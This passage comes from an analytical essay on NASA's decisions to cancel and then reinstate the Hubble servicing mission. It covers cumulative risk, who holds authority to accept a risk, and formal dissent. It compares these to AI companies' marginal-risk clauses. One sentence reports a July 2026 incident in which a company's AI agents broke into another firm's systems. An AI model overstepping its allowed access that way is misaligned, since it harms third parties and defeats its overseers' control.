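Pastorek's most important objection was that the committee assumed success without proof. The committee found that inspection and repair "can be accomplished" at Hubble, and Pastorek asked how soon and with what resources. He found it "positively remarkable" that the committee treated the end of dangerous foam loss as a fact before any flight had tested it. The committee had judged the robot, which was also unproven, much more harshly.

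The committee could answer that its recommendation was conditional. If the new tank failed, the station flights would stop too, and NASA would send nobody to Hubble. The committee proposed making the Hubble trip no earlier than the seventh flight after the shuttle's return, so six crews would have used the tank first. The robot had to work for the mission to achieve anything, whereas a crew would need the repair method only after an accident. These are good reasons to prepare for the flight, which was the choice O'Keefe faced in 2004, but they do little to support the finding, which the committee stated without the condition.

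Pastorek also objected that the committee ignored launch delays. One shuttle launch in 2002 was delayed by nearly two weeks, partly because of bad weather at an emergency landing site in Spain, even though the weather at the launch site was perfect. A crew stranded at Hubble might have as little as 17 days of air and power, so a similar delay to a rescue launch could kill them.

This danger is serious, but a crew at the station faced it too. *NASA Should Use Space Shuttle to Service Hubble* (Berger, 2004) reports NASA officials' estimates, given when the committee reported, that the station could support a stranded crew for about 45 days and that a rescue shuttle might launch within 35. The same two-week delay would have used up that ten-day margin. With a rescue shuttle already on the pad, the wait before any delay would have been much shorter. The station crew still had the advantage if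 the delay was longer and its supplies lasted the full 90 days, but the gap was narrower than the comparison of 17 days with 30 suggests.

His third complaint was that a rescue shuttle might suffer the same damage as the one it was going to save. Foam had struck Atlantis only two flights before Columbia. The committee did not discuss the choice NASA's administrator would then face, between launching a rescue before anyone understood the fault and waiting while the crew ran out of air.

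It could have replied that the station would give NASA only a few more weeks, and that NASA spent more than two years on its repairs after Columbia. Some faults might be fixed quickly, but a crew at the station could easily face the same dilemma. That answer weakens Pastorek's case for preferring the station, but it also makes the total risk look worse. A rescue endangers a second crew wherever the first is stranded, and comparing the two destinations leaves out the risks they share.

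Finally, Pastorek pointed out that the committee said nothing about schedule pressure. The committee wanted the flight as early as possible and named a slot in July 2006, a year before the slot NASA said it would use if the flight went ahead. But the CAIB had found that the pressure before the Columbia accident came from the space station's schedule, so such pressure was hardly unique to Hubble.

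### One more flight

In a footnote, Pastorek estimated the risk of losing a shuttle on the station flights. Of the shuttle's 113 flights, 111, or 98.23 percent, had ended safely. If each new flight has the same chance p of ending safely, and one flight's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of completing n flights without a loss is pⁿ. He calculated this with p at 98.23 percent and again at 99 percent, his guess for a repaired shuttle.

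| Chance that one flight ends safely | 25 flights without a loss | 26 flights without a loss | Cost of the 26th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.23% (the record) | 64.0% | 62.9% | 1.1 points |
| 99% (Pastorek's guess) | 77.8% | 77.0% | 0.8 points |

Neither rate is precise, because two losses are too few to estimate one closely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of losing a shuttle runs from about 0.2 to 6 percent per flight.

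The committee had arrived at nearly the same number, writing that a Hubble flight would add "approximately a percent" to the total risk. The two sides disagreed about what to compare it with. The committee compared it with the danger of the whole station programme, which by Pastorek's figures had a 22 to 36 percent chance of losing at least one crew, so one more point looked small. Pastorek instead asked whether the science was worth risking seven lives.

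Measuring a flight by its effect on the series also makes later flights look safer than they are. After n flights, one more lowers the chance of a perfect run by pⁿ(1 − p), which gets smaller as n grows. On the shuttle's record, the first flight of a new series lowers that chance by 1.8 percentage points and the 26th by only 1.1. The 26th flight has a smaller effect because there is already a 36 percent chance that an earlier flight has ended in disaster. Its own crew would still run the full risk of 1.8 percent, or about 1 in 57.

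### How small additions become a large total

Each of the 25 station flights could have passed the committee's test, since each added only about one percentage point to the risk of the rest. Together they added at least 22 points. As a hypothetical example, suppose NASA had capped the chance of losing a crew before the shuttle retired at 25 percent. If each flight had a 99 percent chance of returning its crew safely, the risk would reach 24.5 percent after 28 flights and 25.3 percent after the 29th. The 29th flight would be no riskier than the others, so anyone who considered only the risk each flight added would approve both it and the 30th, even though both exceed the cap.

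The baseline for a comparison can also rise as each accepted risk becomes the standard for the next. Ten changes that each add 0.1 percentage points to a 1 percent risk will double it, though each increase looks small next to the risk already accepted. NASA had come to accept foam damage in much this way before the Columbia accident.

Total risk also has a weakness when an agency applies it to one flight and not to the others. If a risk of 1 in 57 was too high for Hubble, it was too high for the station, and the committee was right to press NASA on this. But NASA could also have been consistent by flying fewer missions to the station, which was closer to Gehman's advice to fly as few missions as possible. Or it could have replaced one station flight with a Hubble flight, leaving the total risk about the same. NASA would then have had to decide which of its planned flights was least valuable.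 The committee did not ask NASA to do this because it had taken the station flights as given.

### When the comparison is with a rival's AI

AI companies make the same kind of argument under the name *marginal risk*. A company may argue that its system adds little danger because people can already get something similar elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a clause of this kind. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. Before doing so, it must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's,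 and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

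Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI measures a model's danger against a fixed baseline. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021, no matter how many dangerous models appear later. The clause about rivals, by contrast, lets OpenAI adjust its protections against a moving baseline.

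Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot unilaterally follow its recommendations for the whole industry. It may now argue that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

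Anthropic accepts certain duties when it uses this argument, which the blogger thezvi paraphrased in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as "you should see the other guy". If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because of the comparison with its rivals, it must publish that comparison, how much it affected the decision, what benefits the company expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The company must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

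The case for such clauses is that a company controls only its own systems. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, says earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Another, simpler argument is that if a criminal can get the same help from another company's model, withholding it prevents little harm and deprives honest users of it.

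The argument against considering only added risk is that small risks add up, as they did across the station flights. If five companies each have a system with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, each can truthfully report that it adds about one percentage point to the risk from the other four. Together they impose a risk of nearly 5 percent. NASA could at least have added up the risk of its flights and cancelled some, but none of the five companies has authority over the total. Each sees the other four as unavoidable, and they see it the same way. A government would not have to treat any of them as unavoidable.

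OpenAI's conditions prevent some of this, because a company that must stay more protective than its rival cannot lower its safeguards to the rival's level. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower theirs. OpenAI also assesses each relaxation separately for its effect on overall risk, so several small ones could be approved one after another.

The argument also works much better for misuse than for harm that a system does on its own. Two similar models are partly substitutes for an attacker, who needs only one. When systems might cause harm themselves, each one adds its own risk, as each shuttle flight does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which the company's own agents broke into another company's systems, among the signs of growing risk. That break-in would have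 been just as harmful if a rival had equally capable agents. A company deciding whether to restart after such an incident can therefore learn little from what its competitors have released.

Anthropic comes closer to addressing total risk. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their protections. In the more likely case, where several companies are close together and some are careless, it must disclose the total risk and justify continuing, but its policy sets no limit on that risk.

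A company that wants to restart a system after an incident also has to choose what to compare it with. The version that caused the incident is the easiest standard to meet, because almost any repair, even an inadequate one, will make the system safer than that version. If the standard is a competitor's product, the competitor can lower it by releasing something less safe. The company can also compare restarting the system with leaving it off, which corresponds to keeping the Hubble crew at home. This is the only one of the three comparisons in which the added risk includes everything the restart would bring back.

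## What changed before the 2006 decision to fly

The National Research Council's advice did not change NASA's decision. O'Keefe resigned five days after the council reported in December 2004, and left in February with his plans for Hubble unchanged. He has always maintained that the telescope had nothing to do with his resignation, according to *Not Yet Imagined* (2023), NASA's history of Hubble's operations. NASA reversed the decision nearly two years after the council's report.

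A refusal can become an approval because of new facts, new safety measures, a different standard or a different decision-maker, and the Hubble reversal involved all four. A school that refused to send a coach over an icy mountain pass might send it a week later because the ice has melted, the coach now has snow chains, the head teacher has decided to accept a greater risk of a crash, or a new head is keen on trips. The old head could approve the trip because of melted ice or snow chains without giving up any principle. Accepting more risk needs its own justification. A change of head doesn't by itself justify the trip, though a new head may see good reasons that the old one missed.

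### Griffin's promise to look again

Michael Griffin, an engineer and physicist, told the Senate at his confirmation hearing in April 2005 that NASA should reassess the cancellation "in light of what we learn after we return to flight" (quoted in Space.com's commentary *Griffin Should Reverse Outrageous Hubble Decision*). He had recently chaired a review that found the robotic mission infeasible. According to the blog Life at the Frontier (2005), he thought this left a choice between sending a shuttle and sending a spacecraft to bring Hubble down safely.

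Griffin acted before there was any new evidence from the shuttle. On 29 April, about two weeks into the job, he said he would direct engineers at Goddard, the NASA centre that runs Hubble, to prepare on the assumption that a shuttle mission would go ahead. SpaceNews reported that he would make the final decision only after a safe return to flight. O'Keefe had refused to prepare because he thought preparation would create pressure to fly, while Griffin thought waiting would lose the telescope. Both dangers were real, but Griffin's order had the advantage of giving people at NASA the job of finding out how a shuttle could go to Hubble safely.

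Griffin hoped they would find that the mission could fly. In late 2005 he called the Hubble flight the best use of a single shuttle mission he could conceive of, Spaceflight Now reported. According to SpaceDaily's *Griffin Vows To Send Shuttle Mission To Hubble* (2006), he promised astronomers in January that NASA would fly it "if at all possible". Three years later he showed NASA's staff a coin from Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, with the words "Yes, If" on the back. O'Connor had condensed a remark Griffin made about wanting "to find a way to get to yes", and Griffin thought the remark might have been about Hubble (NASA transcript, 2009). "Yes, if" is useful when it makes engineers name the conditions for going ahead, but staff who know which answer their chief wants may be too quick to find that the conditions have been met.

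### Twelve conditions out of fifteen

In the March 2004 white paper, NASA promised to satisfy all 15 of the Columbia board's conditions before the next launch. In June 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group (2005) found that NASA had satisfied 12 of them.

NASA had not stopped the tank from shedding dangerous debris. The board had asked it to "initiate an aggressive program" to do so, which the Task Group took to mean that NASA had to succeed. The Task Group concluded that the tank "will always shed debris", perhaps in pieces large enough to do significant damage. NASA had also failed to make the orbiter tough enough to withstand such debris, because it dropped its long-term plan for this when President Bush decided to retire the shuttle by 2010.

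The remaining unmet recommendation was 6.4-1, on inspecting and repairing the heat shield, which had been central to the Hubble cancellation. The Task Group's members agreed about what the repair methods could do but disagreed about how much testing NASA had to do before relying on them. They narrowly decided that the methods were not mature enough. They found that NASA had met the inspection part, but its method relied partly on photographs taken from the space station. The group assessed only the parts of the recommendation that applied to the next two flights, both to the station, so it did not judge whether NASA could inspect and repair a shuttle at Hubble.

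*Board* (Harwood, 2005) reports that members of the group thought the three failures were partly due to how the board had worded its recommendations. The group's chairman, who had piloted the first shuttle flight after Challenger, said he would be willing to fly on the next one. Seven members were less comfortable and published their own observations in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They warned that when mandatory achievements become "goals" because they prove difficult, everyone learns that "nothing is mandatory". They also thought that O'Keefe's promise to comply with the whole Columbia report may have been a mistake, because NASA had not weighed the board's recommendations against the other dangers it was tracking.

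NASA accepted the remaining risk and prepared to launch. It had therefore given up on full compliance for flights to the station more than a year before Griffin reinstated the Hubble flight.

### The flights of 2005 and 2006

Discovery launched on flight STS-114 on 26 July 2005, and its tank shed foam again. Engineers had expected the largest pieces to be about the size of a marshmallow. Several were too big to be safe, according to Space.com's *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. NASA grounded the fleet a second time, and no shuttle flew for almost a year.

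The foam came from ramps that protected cables and pipes on the outside of the tank from the rush of air. The Return to Flight Task Group had described these ramps as large, thick and sprayed by hand, and noted that they had lost foam on two early flights. NASA rebuilt part of one ramp but otherwise left them alone, because it had seen no foam come off them since it redesigned them after the second loss. The Columbia board had criticised NASA for relying on past success in this way.

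The rest of the flight went better. The crew inspected the heat shield and tested repair methods, and one astronaut went outside to adjust parts of the shield on the shuttle's underside.

NASA then removed the ramps. Discovery flew again in July 2006, on STS-121, although the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety had objected at the readiness review. Atlantis followed in September on STS-115. NASA counts both flights as free of heat-shield problems. Foam was not the only thing that could strike a shuttle, however, and a small object harmlessly hit one of Atlantis's radiators in orbit.

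When Griffin reinstated the Hubble mission, he cited the success of the three flights since Columbia, as did the European Space Agency (ESA), a partner in Hubble. But only two of those flights tested the tank without the ramps. The first flew with them and showed that the initial repair had failed.

Two good flights are weak evidence by themselves. Before Columbia, the part of the tank responsible for the accident had lost foam on nearly 10 percent of the flights where cameras could see it. If the chance of losing a dangerous piece were 10 percent per flight, two flights in a row would still avoid it 81 percent of the time (0.9²). The better evidence was that engineers had found the part that shed the foam and removed it. They also now had cameras to watch the tank, whereas on about 30 percent of earlier missions nobody could tell whether it had lost any foam. Nine more shuttle flights would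 take place before Atlantis left for Hubble, giving NASA other chances to find out if it was wrong.

### The reasons Griffin gave

Griffin held two long technical meetings with engineers and managers in the last week of October 2006 and announced his decision at Goddard on the 31st. In his statement, which Spaceflight Now printed, he said NASA had spent the last three shuttle missions analysing what a Hubble repair would require, and that the results had "convinced us that we are able to conduct a safe and effective servicing mission". He acknowledged that all spaceflight carries risk but said preserving the telescope justified it. NASA later attributed the reversal to two years of safety review and study, but Griffin's public case that day was qualitative.

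He gave reporters more practical reasons in a press conference transcribed by SpaceRef. He said the mission would fit without serious strain between the station flights, which had priority by law and presidential policy. It would cost about $900 million in total, but NASA had already spent much of that. Keeping the Hubble team going for another 18 months at $12 million a month would cost $216 million, and a tank and boosters would cost about $100 million. Preparing the launch would add to that.

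He also had an answer to O'Keefe's fear that schedule pressure would force NASA to choose between launching before it was ready and losing Hubble. NASA was aiming for May 2008, and its engineers gave Hubble an even chance of still having two working gyroscopes that October. If the gyroscopes failed sooner, the crew could still go later. The batteries set a firmer limit, because the telescope would probably be ruined about two days after losing power, but engineers expected them to last well into 2009. NASA now had time to delay the launch if necessary, largely because engineers had extended the life of the batteries and gyroscopes.

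Griffin said NASA had needed only to see "a path through the wilderness" to make the announcement, and the engineers had 18 months to find better ways of following it. He was approving preparation for the flight, and the go/no-go decision would come just before launch. O'Keefe had wanted much more assurance before letting the preparation continue. Griffin's standard suits an early decision better, because much of the proof O'Keefe wanted could come only from doing the work. But it is safe only if NASA can still decide not to launch, which could be harder once it has trained a crew and put a shuttle on the pad.

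### Inspection, repair and rescue at Hubble

In its 2004 white paper, NASA had called inspection with a boom, away from the station, "an unknown risk". By late 2006, shuttle crews had used the boom on flights to the station. The Hubble crew would use it to scan the heat shield before reaching the telescope and after leaving it. For repairs, an astronaut would work from the end of the boom, as the National Research Council had expected. William Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, said that station crews had demonstrated these techniques "to a small extent" and would do more before the Hubble flight. The repair materials had also improved, although the Task Group had expected repairs in orbit to remain limited for as long as the shuttle flew.

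NASA's astronauts and engineers disagreed about whether the mission needed a second shuttle ready for a rescue. Griffin said that statistically it did not, because an accident that no rescue could help with was much more likely than damage that stranded the crew. He kept the rescue shuttle anyway to cover the small chance that the crew would be stranded.

The crew would carry enough supplies to last at least 25 days. Planners told Harwood that a rescue could launch within a week of the Hubble flight if both of the shuttle's launch pads were available, but would take about 15 days at best with only one. The second pad raised the margin from about 10 days to about 18. The trip to Hubble and the transfer of the crew would use up some of that time. The crew might survive the two-week weather delay that Pastorek feared, but only if both pads were available. The programme to return astronauts to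 the Moon was waiting to convert the second pad, and had to keep it fit for a shuttle launch. Otherwise the plan was fairly cheap, since the rescue shuttle would fly an ordinary station mission if nobody needed it.

Endeavour took its place on the second pad on 20 April 2009, ready for a flight numbered STS-400. By then NASA's flight directors had reviewed both missions together (Ceccacci, Knight and Dye (2009), in *STS-125/HST SM4 & STS-400/LON MOD Flight Readiness Review*). The drawbacks NASA had listed in 2004, such as the transfer between shuttles in spacesuits, remained, but NASA had decided to accept them.

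Scott Altman, who commanded the Hubble mission, said in 2006 that it would be significantly safer than his previous trip to the telescope in 2002. He was very probably right, but the 2002 flight was easy to improve on, because its crew had the old tank, no boom and no rescue shuttle.

### The debris estimate

An early estimate put the debris risk for the Hubble flight at 1 in 185, above NASA's limit of 1 in 200. The limit dated from a 1996 shuttle programme directive, quoted in an earlier National Research Council report. NASA kept the limit, refined the calculation and changed how the shuttle would fly. Atlantis would travel as much as possible with its tail forward and its cargo bay facing the Earth, according to Space.com's *Space Debris Risk Refined for Hubble Repair Flight*. The estimate fell to 1 in 229.

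The debris risk for a station flight was usually about 1 in 300, or 0.33 percent, according to *Space junk raises risks for Hubble repair mission* (Associated Press, 2009). The Hubble flight's risk fell from 0.54 to 0.44 percent after NASA changed the flight and improved the estimate, leaving it about a tenth of a percentage point higher than a station flight's.

With the estimate over the limit, the flight would have needed a waiver from the top of the agency (Morring (2008), in *Chinese ASAT test, other factors make debris biggest Hubble risk*). In the spring of 2009, that decision was still expected at a readiness review on 30 April (Universe Today, *NASA Weighing Debris Hit Risk for Hubble Repair Mission*). The shuttle programme was due to discuss the debris on 20 and 21 April, before the space operations directorate's final review on the 30th (Gebhardt (2009), in *STS-125*). That review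 cleared Atlantis to fly, according to NASA. Griffin, who had reinstated the mission, left the agency in January, so neither he nor the administrator who cancelled it was in charge when it received final approval.

In orbit, sensors in Atlantis's right wing recorded what was probably a debris strike on panel 11. Spaceflight Now reported that its force was about a tenth of what could cause noticeable damage. The crew inspected the heat shield again after releasing Hubble, and the lead flight director said nobody was worried about anything specific (*Dodging Space Junk*).

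### Could O'Keefe have agreed?

The 2004 requirements are one test of the reversal. By the time Atlantis flew, NASA had met some of them and relaxed or dropped others.

| Requirement in 2004 | Position when Atlantis flew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meet all 15 conditions for return to flight | 12 met before the 2005 launch; NASA accepted the risk from the rest | Relaxed |
| Inspect the heat shield without the station | Camera boom, used before and after the visit to Hubble | Met |
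| Repair it without the station | An astronaut on the boom, with a limited range of repairs | Partly met |
| A safe haven for the crew | None; at least 25 days aboard a damaged shuttle | Dropped |
| A rescue shuttle | Endeavour on the neighbouring pad | Met |
| Be ready before the telescope fails | Hubble's batteries outlasted the delays | Met |

If O'Keefe had insisted on full compliance and a safe haven, he would have had to refuse the mission again. But full compliance would also have grounded the station flights, and before he left, NASA had limited its safe-haven requirement to the first two station flights. He could have agreed to the mission if he had read the repair recommendation as Gehman did, as a call for NASA's best effort, and accepted the rescue shuttle and extra supplies in place of a safe haven. Both steps would have been reasonable in 2006, after NASA had flown the boom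 and removed the ramps, but much harder to defend in January 2004, before it had done either.

O'Keefe's forecast had also proved wrong. According to NASA, he believed a crew could reach Hubble before it stopped working only if he made an exception to his commitment to the board. By 2006 the shuttle had improved and the telescope was expected to last longer, so any exception would have been smaller.

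The flight was therefore defensible mostly because of new facts and new safety measures. The relaxed standard mattered too, although NASA had relaxed it for the whole shuttle fleet first. Griffin's influence is harder to measure. He repeated his promise in January 2006, after one tank had shed dangerous foam and before the next had flown, which suggests that the foam loss had delayed his plans without changing his mind. He did, however, wait for two more flights before deciding. NASA Watch, a website that follows the agency, wrote that October that approval had not been "a slam dunk for quite some time", because NASA had a lot to prove to him. O'Keefe might have accepted the evidence of 2006, but under his policy NASA would have produced only part of it. The boom and the safer tank came from the station programme, but NASA planned how to use them at Hubble because Griffin had ordered it to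 prepare.

### Congress and the astronomers

Griffin was able to reinstate the mission because other people had kept campaigning for it. Beckwith, the Hubble institute's director, encouraged the mission's supporters, and the astronomer John Bahcall lobbied Congress in ways that Beckwith could not. They argued that O'Keefe had no formal risk analysis to support his safety argument. Twenty-six retired astronauts signed a petition asking President Bush to restore the flight.

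Senator Mikulski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that oversaw NASA's budget, had more power. She and the subcommittee's chairman pressed O'Keefe at a hearing in March 2004 until he agreed to the outside studies. In a statement quoted by the American Institute of Physics, she said she also led the effort that added $300 million to NASA's budget. In the House, Mark Udall got a passage on Hubble into the 2005 law that authorised NASA's programmes (House Science Committee Democrats' *Udall Hails Hubble Servicing Mission Decision* (2006)). The robotic project also helped, although NASA dropped it in March 2005. Grunsfeld thought that without it the agency would have broken up the Hubble team and ended its contracts.

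The astronomers' support depended partly on which NASA budget paid for the mission. Beckwith and the Nobel laureate Joseph Taylor told a House committee in February 2005 that most scientists would oppose the mission if its whole cost, more than $1 billion, came out of NASA's science budget. They wanted most of the money to come from the human spaceflight budget, as it had for earlier visits.

Political pressure did not make the shuttle any safer. It can secure money, studies and time, and here it kept the repair mission possible when O'Keefe had meant to rule it out. It would have been an improper reason to accept a danger to the crew. There is no sign that Griffin overrode engineers who opposed the flight, since he said that he had met nobody at NASA who did. But the engineers all knew what he hoped to hear, and Mikulski was in the audience when he announced the decision.

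### Why the safe landing does not settle it

Atlantis landed safely on 24 May 2009, and Hubble was better than it had ever been. A safe landing was likely even if the flight was far too dangerous, so the outcome doesn't show that Griffin was right and O'Keefe wrong.

Suppose that before launch an observer thought the chance of disaster was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. The chance of a safe landing would be 99 percent at the lower risk and 90 percent at the higher one. After seeing Atlantis land, the observer should raise the probability that the risk was the lower one only slightly, from 50 percent to 99/(99 + 90), or 52 percent. A disaster would have changed that probability much more, cutting it to 1/(1 + 10), or 9 percent. Even then, the decision to fly could have been reasonable but unlucky.

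Before the Columbia accident, NASA mistakenly took safe landings as evidence that foam damage did not matter. The landing of Atlantis likewise does not show that the rescue shuttle was a waste, just as a year without a fire does not show that a house did not need insurance.

It is fairer to judge the two administrators by what each knew, or could have found out, when he decided. The evidence in 2003 gave O'Keefe good reason not to launch then, but only a weak case for ruling out a flight three years later. Griffin had good reason to prepare for a flight based on the evidence in 2006, but no one could justify a launch until the later flights and reviews were done. Instrument readings, such as the force of the strike on panel 11, were better evidence for judging the next shuttle flight than Atlantis's return.

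## Who may accept a risk, who may object, and what is written down

O'Keefe cancelled the Hubble mission and Griffin reinstated it, and neither needed the agreement of anyone outside NASA. Each held the *acceptance authority*, the power to commit an organisation to an operation despite a stated residual risk. The holder can also refuse the risk, as O'Keefe did.

### Investigation, advice and veto

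People often call a review independent without saying what the reviewers are allowed to do. If a school bus crashes on a mountain pass, an accident investigator can explain why it left the road, a forecaster can warn the head teacher that the pass will freeze again tonight, and a police officer can close the road. None of them works for the school, but only the police officer can stop the next trip. An *independent investigation* establishes what happened, *independent advice* recommends what to do next, and an *independent veto* stops an operation until somebody outside the organisation agrees to it.

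| Body | Relation to NASA | Role | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Accident Investigation Board | NASA set it up, under an outside chairman | Investigated the accident and recommended conditions for flying again | No |
| Return to Flight Task Group | NASA appointed it | Checked whether NASA had met those conditions | No |
| National Research Council committee | Outside NASA | Advised on how to repair Hubble | No |
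| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Congress told NASA to form it | Advises the administrator and reports every year to Congress | No |
| NASA's safety chief and chief engineer | Inside NASA | Advise, and can refuse to concur | Only until the administrator decides |

The Columbia board was more powerful than the table suggests, because O'Keefe had promised in advance to do whatever it recommended. But that power depended on NASA keeping the promise. In 2005 the agency launched with three of the board's conditions unmet, by the Task Group's count, and nobody had the power to stop it.

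NASA reinstated the Hubble repair mission without independent approval. The National Research Council's advice did not bind O'Keefe, and Griffin decided after consulting NASA's own staff. Congress had real power over the mission's funding, but its funding decisions were not judgments that the flight was safe.

Griffin thought this was how things should work. He told reporters in June 2006 that "advisors advise" and the administrator has to decide, according to SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). A good argument for his view is that an outside body with a veto might refuse too often, because it would be blamed for an accident but probably not for a telescope that failed for lack of repair. The argument against it is that an administrator also wants the agency's programmes to succeed, and may approve too often. A company that invites outsiders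 to investigate an AI incident likewise still has to decide who approves the restart.

### How NASA accepts a risk today

NASA now has detailed rules for accepting a risk. The main ones are in NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), which NASA lists as valid until April 2027. Others are in a governance directive, NASA (2023), and in an interim directive on spaceflight programmes from December 2024, which NASA extended to the end of January 2026 while it prepared a replacement. Applied to the danger of orbiting debris on the Hubble flight, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

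1. Engineers describe the hazard, how likely it is and how bad the result would be. The shuttle programme did this in hazard reports. One might say that, given the amount of debris at Hubble's altitude, a fragment could pierce the heat shield and cause the loss of the shuttle and its crew.
2. They reduce the danger, for instance by flying the shuttle tail first, and state the residual risk. A manager may accept a risk to safety only on a finding that NASA has done everything practical to reduce it. NASA must also track the combined effect of all the risks it has accepted.
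3. The *technical authorities*, who are responsible for engineering, safety and health, concur or refuse. They judge whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept this risk, and whether the risk is acceptable.
4. The people in danger consent. For astronauts, an official spokesperson and their chain of command do this formally on their behalf.
5. Managers take the remaining risks to a *flight readiness review*, a formal meeting shortly before launch. Deciding to proceed counts as accepting those risks, even if nobody calls it that.
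6. One manager signs a form that gives the case for accepting the risk, the assumptions behind it, the total risk and the criteria for accepting it. The technical authorities sign with their own positions. The manager reports the decision one level up, and NASA reviews the assumptions at set intervals.
7. Anyone who still disagrees can raise a *formal dissent*. If there is time, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. Management must answer on the record, and the dissenter can appeal all the way to the administrator.

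The rules require one person to sign because a committee can accept a risk without any of its members feeling responsible for it. They also treat relaxing a safety requirement as accepting a risk, so NASA would have needed a signed justification for dropping the safe haven and for each of the board's conditions it left unmet. O'Keefe's cancellation would probably have needed one too, since the rules count moving money between budgets as a key decision and require a record of the alternatives and their advantages and disadvantages.

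The procedure is weaker where people disagree. Under NASA's interim directive, the two sides should, "whenever possible", settle a dispute before anyone acts. If they cannot, a programme manager who thinks it best may go ahead "at risk" during the appeal, after telling the next level of management. That is sensible for a dispute about ordering a part, which NASA can send back, but an appeal against a launch is of little use once the shuttle has left.

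The rule on consent is also stricter for astronauts than for everyone else. NASA's administrator consents for the general public to any danger to people or property. This may be the only workable arrangement, because nobody can ask everyone under a flight path, but it means the head of the agency creating the danger also agrees to it for the people exposed.

### The authority the Columbia board wanted

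The Columbia board had asked for something stronger than concurrence. Before the accident, the shuttle programme was responsible for its own schedule and budget and could also waive its own technical requirements. The board wanted to give control of those requirements, including the sole power to waive them, to an independent technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check independently that the shuttle was ready to launch.

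Such an authority would have come close to holding a veto inside NASA, because a manager would have needed its permission to fly with a known defect. But the conditions for the next launch required only a detailed plan for the authority, so the shuttle could fly before the authority was working.

NASA eventually spread the job across the agency. Technical authority now starts with the administrator, who delegates it through the chief engineer, the safety chief and the chief medical officer to the directors of NASA's centres and to chosen individuals below them. NASA funds these people separately from the programmes they check, and their own centres assess their performance. But a programme's manager has to agree to the appointment of its chief engineer, who is supposed to be a check on that manager.

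The arrangement has lasted. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), an internal decision memo, records that officials first recommended narrowing the scope of technical authority but, after reading comments, left both the scope and the separate funding unchanged.

NASA's process differs from the board's proposal mainly in what happens after a refusal. The board wanted a body whose refusal would stand. At NASA, when a technical authority refuses to concur, the decision moves up a level, and if the disagreement continues, it reaches the administrator. This keeps responsibility with somebody who can also weigh the dangers of not flying. It also means that an engineer's refusal may lead to nothing more for a manager than a difficult meeting with a superior.

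### The readiness review of June 2006

On 17 June 2006, four months before Griffin reinstated the Hubble mission, NASA's top safety official and its chief engineer both opposed launching STS-121. The mission was Discovery's flight to the space station and the second shuttle flight since the Columbia accident. They objected at its two-day readiness review, which filled a room for about 250 people, with more people in overflow rooms.

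NASA had removed the long foam ramps that shed dangerous debris on the previous flight. But 37 smaller foam ramps, called *ice-frost ramps*, still covered the metal brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reported that the largest piece known to have come off one weighed 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away. A piece that size could do catastrophic damage if it came off at the worst time and place. NASA had tested a new design in a wind tunnel, but it failed.

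Engineers put the ramps in the worst category of NASA's risk chart, "probable/catastrophic", which meant that foam would probably do catastrophic damage on one flight if NASA kept the design for about 100 flights. No shuttle had ever flown with a system formally classed as an unacceptable risk. Shuttle programme manager Wayne Hale supported the label because he thought the risk was too great for him to accept alone, but he also recommended that his superiors accept it for a few flights. The label therefore served partly to send the decision to Griffin, as did the limit on debris risk for the Hubble flight.

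Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted against the launch. Scolese wanted to fix the ramps first. Each had to sign a certificate saying that the shuttle was ready, and each wrote on it by hand that he was "no-go" but did not object to the flight going ahead. O'Connor would normally have had to take his dissent to Griffin at a second review, but Griffin had sat through the first one and accepted the risk there.

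Bill Gerstenmaier, who polled the review board, said all its other members voted to fly. Opposition was wider among the engineers. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a review panel at Marshall, the centre responsible for the tank, had also dissented. Marshall's engineers predicted that foam would come off the ramps four times on this flight. Marshall's tank project office still voted to fly, on the condition that NASA redesign the ramps as soon as it could.

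Griffin gave several reasons for overruling O'Connor and Scolese:

- In 114 flights, the ramps had never caused the loss of a shuttle, so he doubted that a disaster was "probable".
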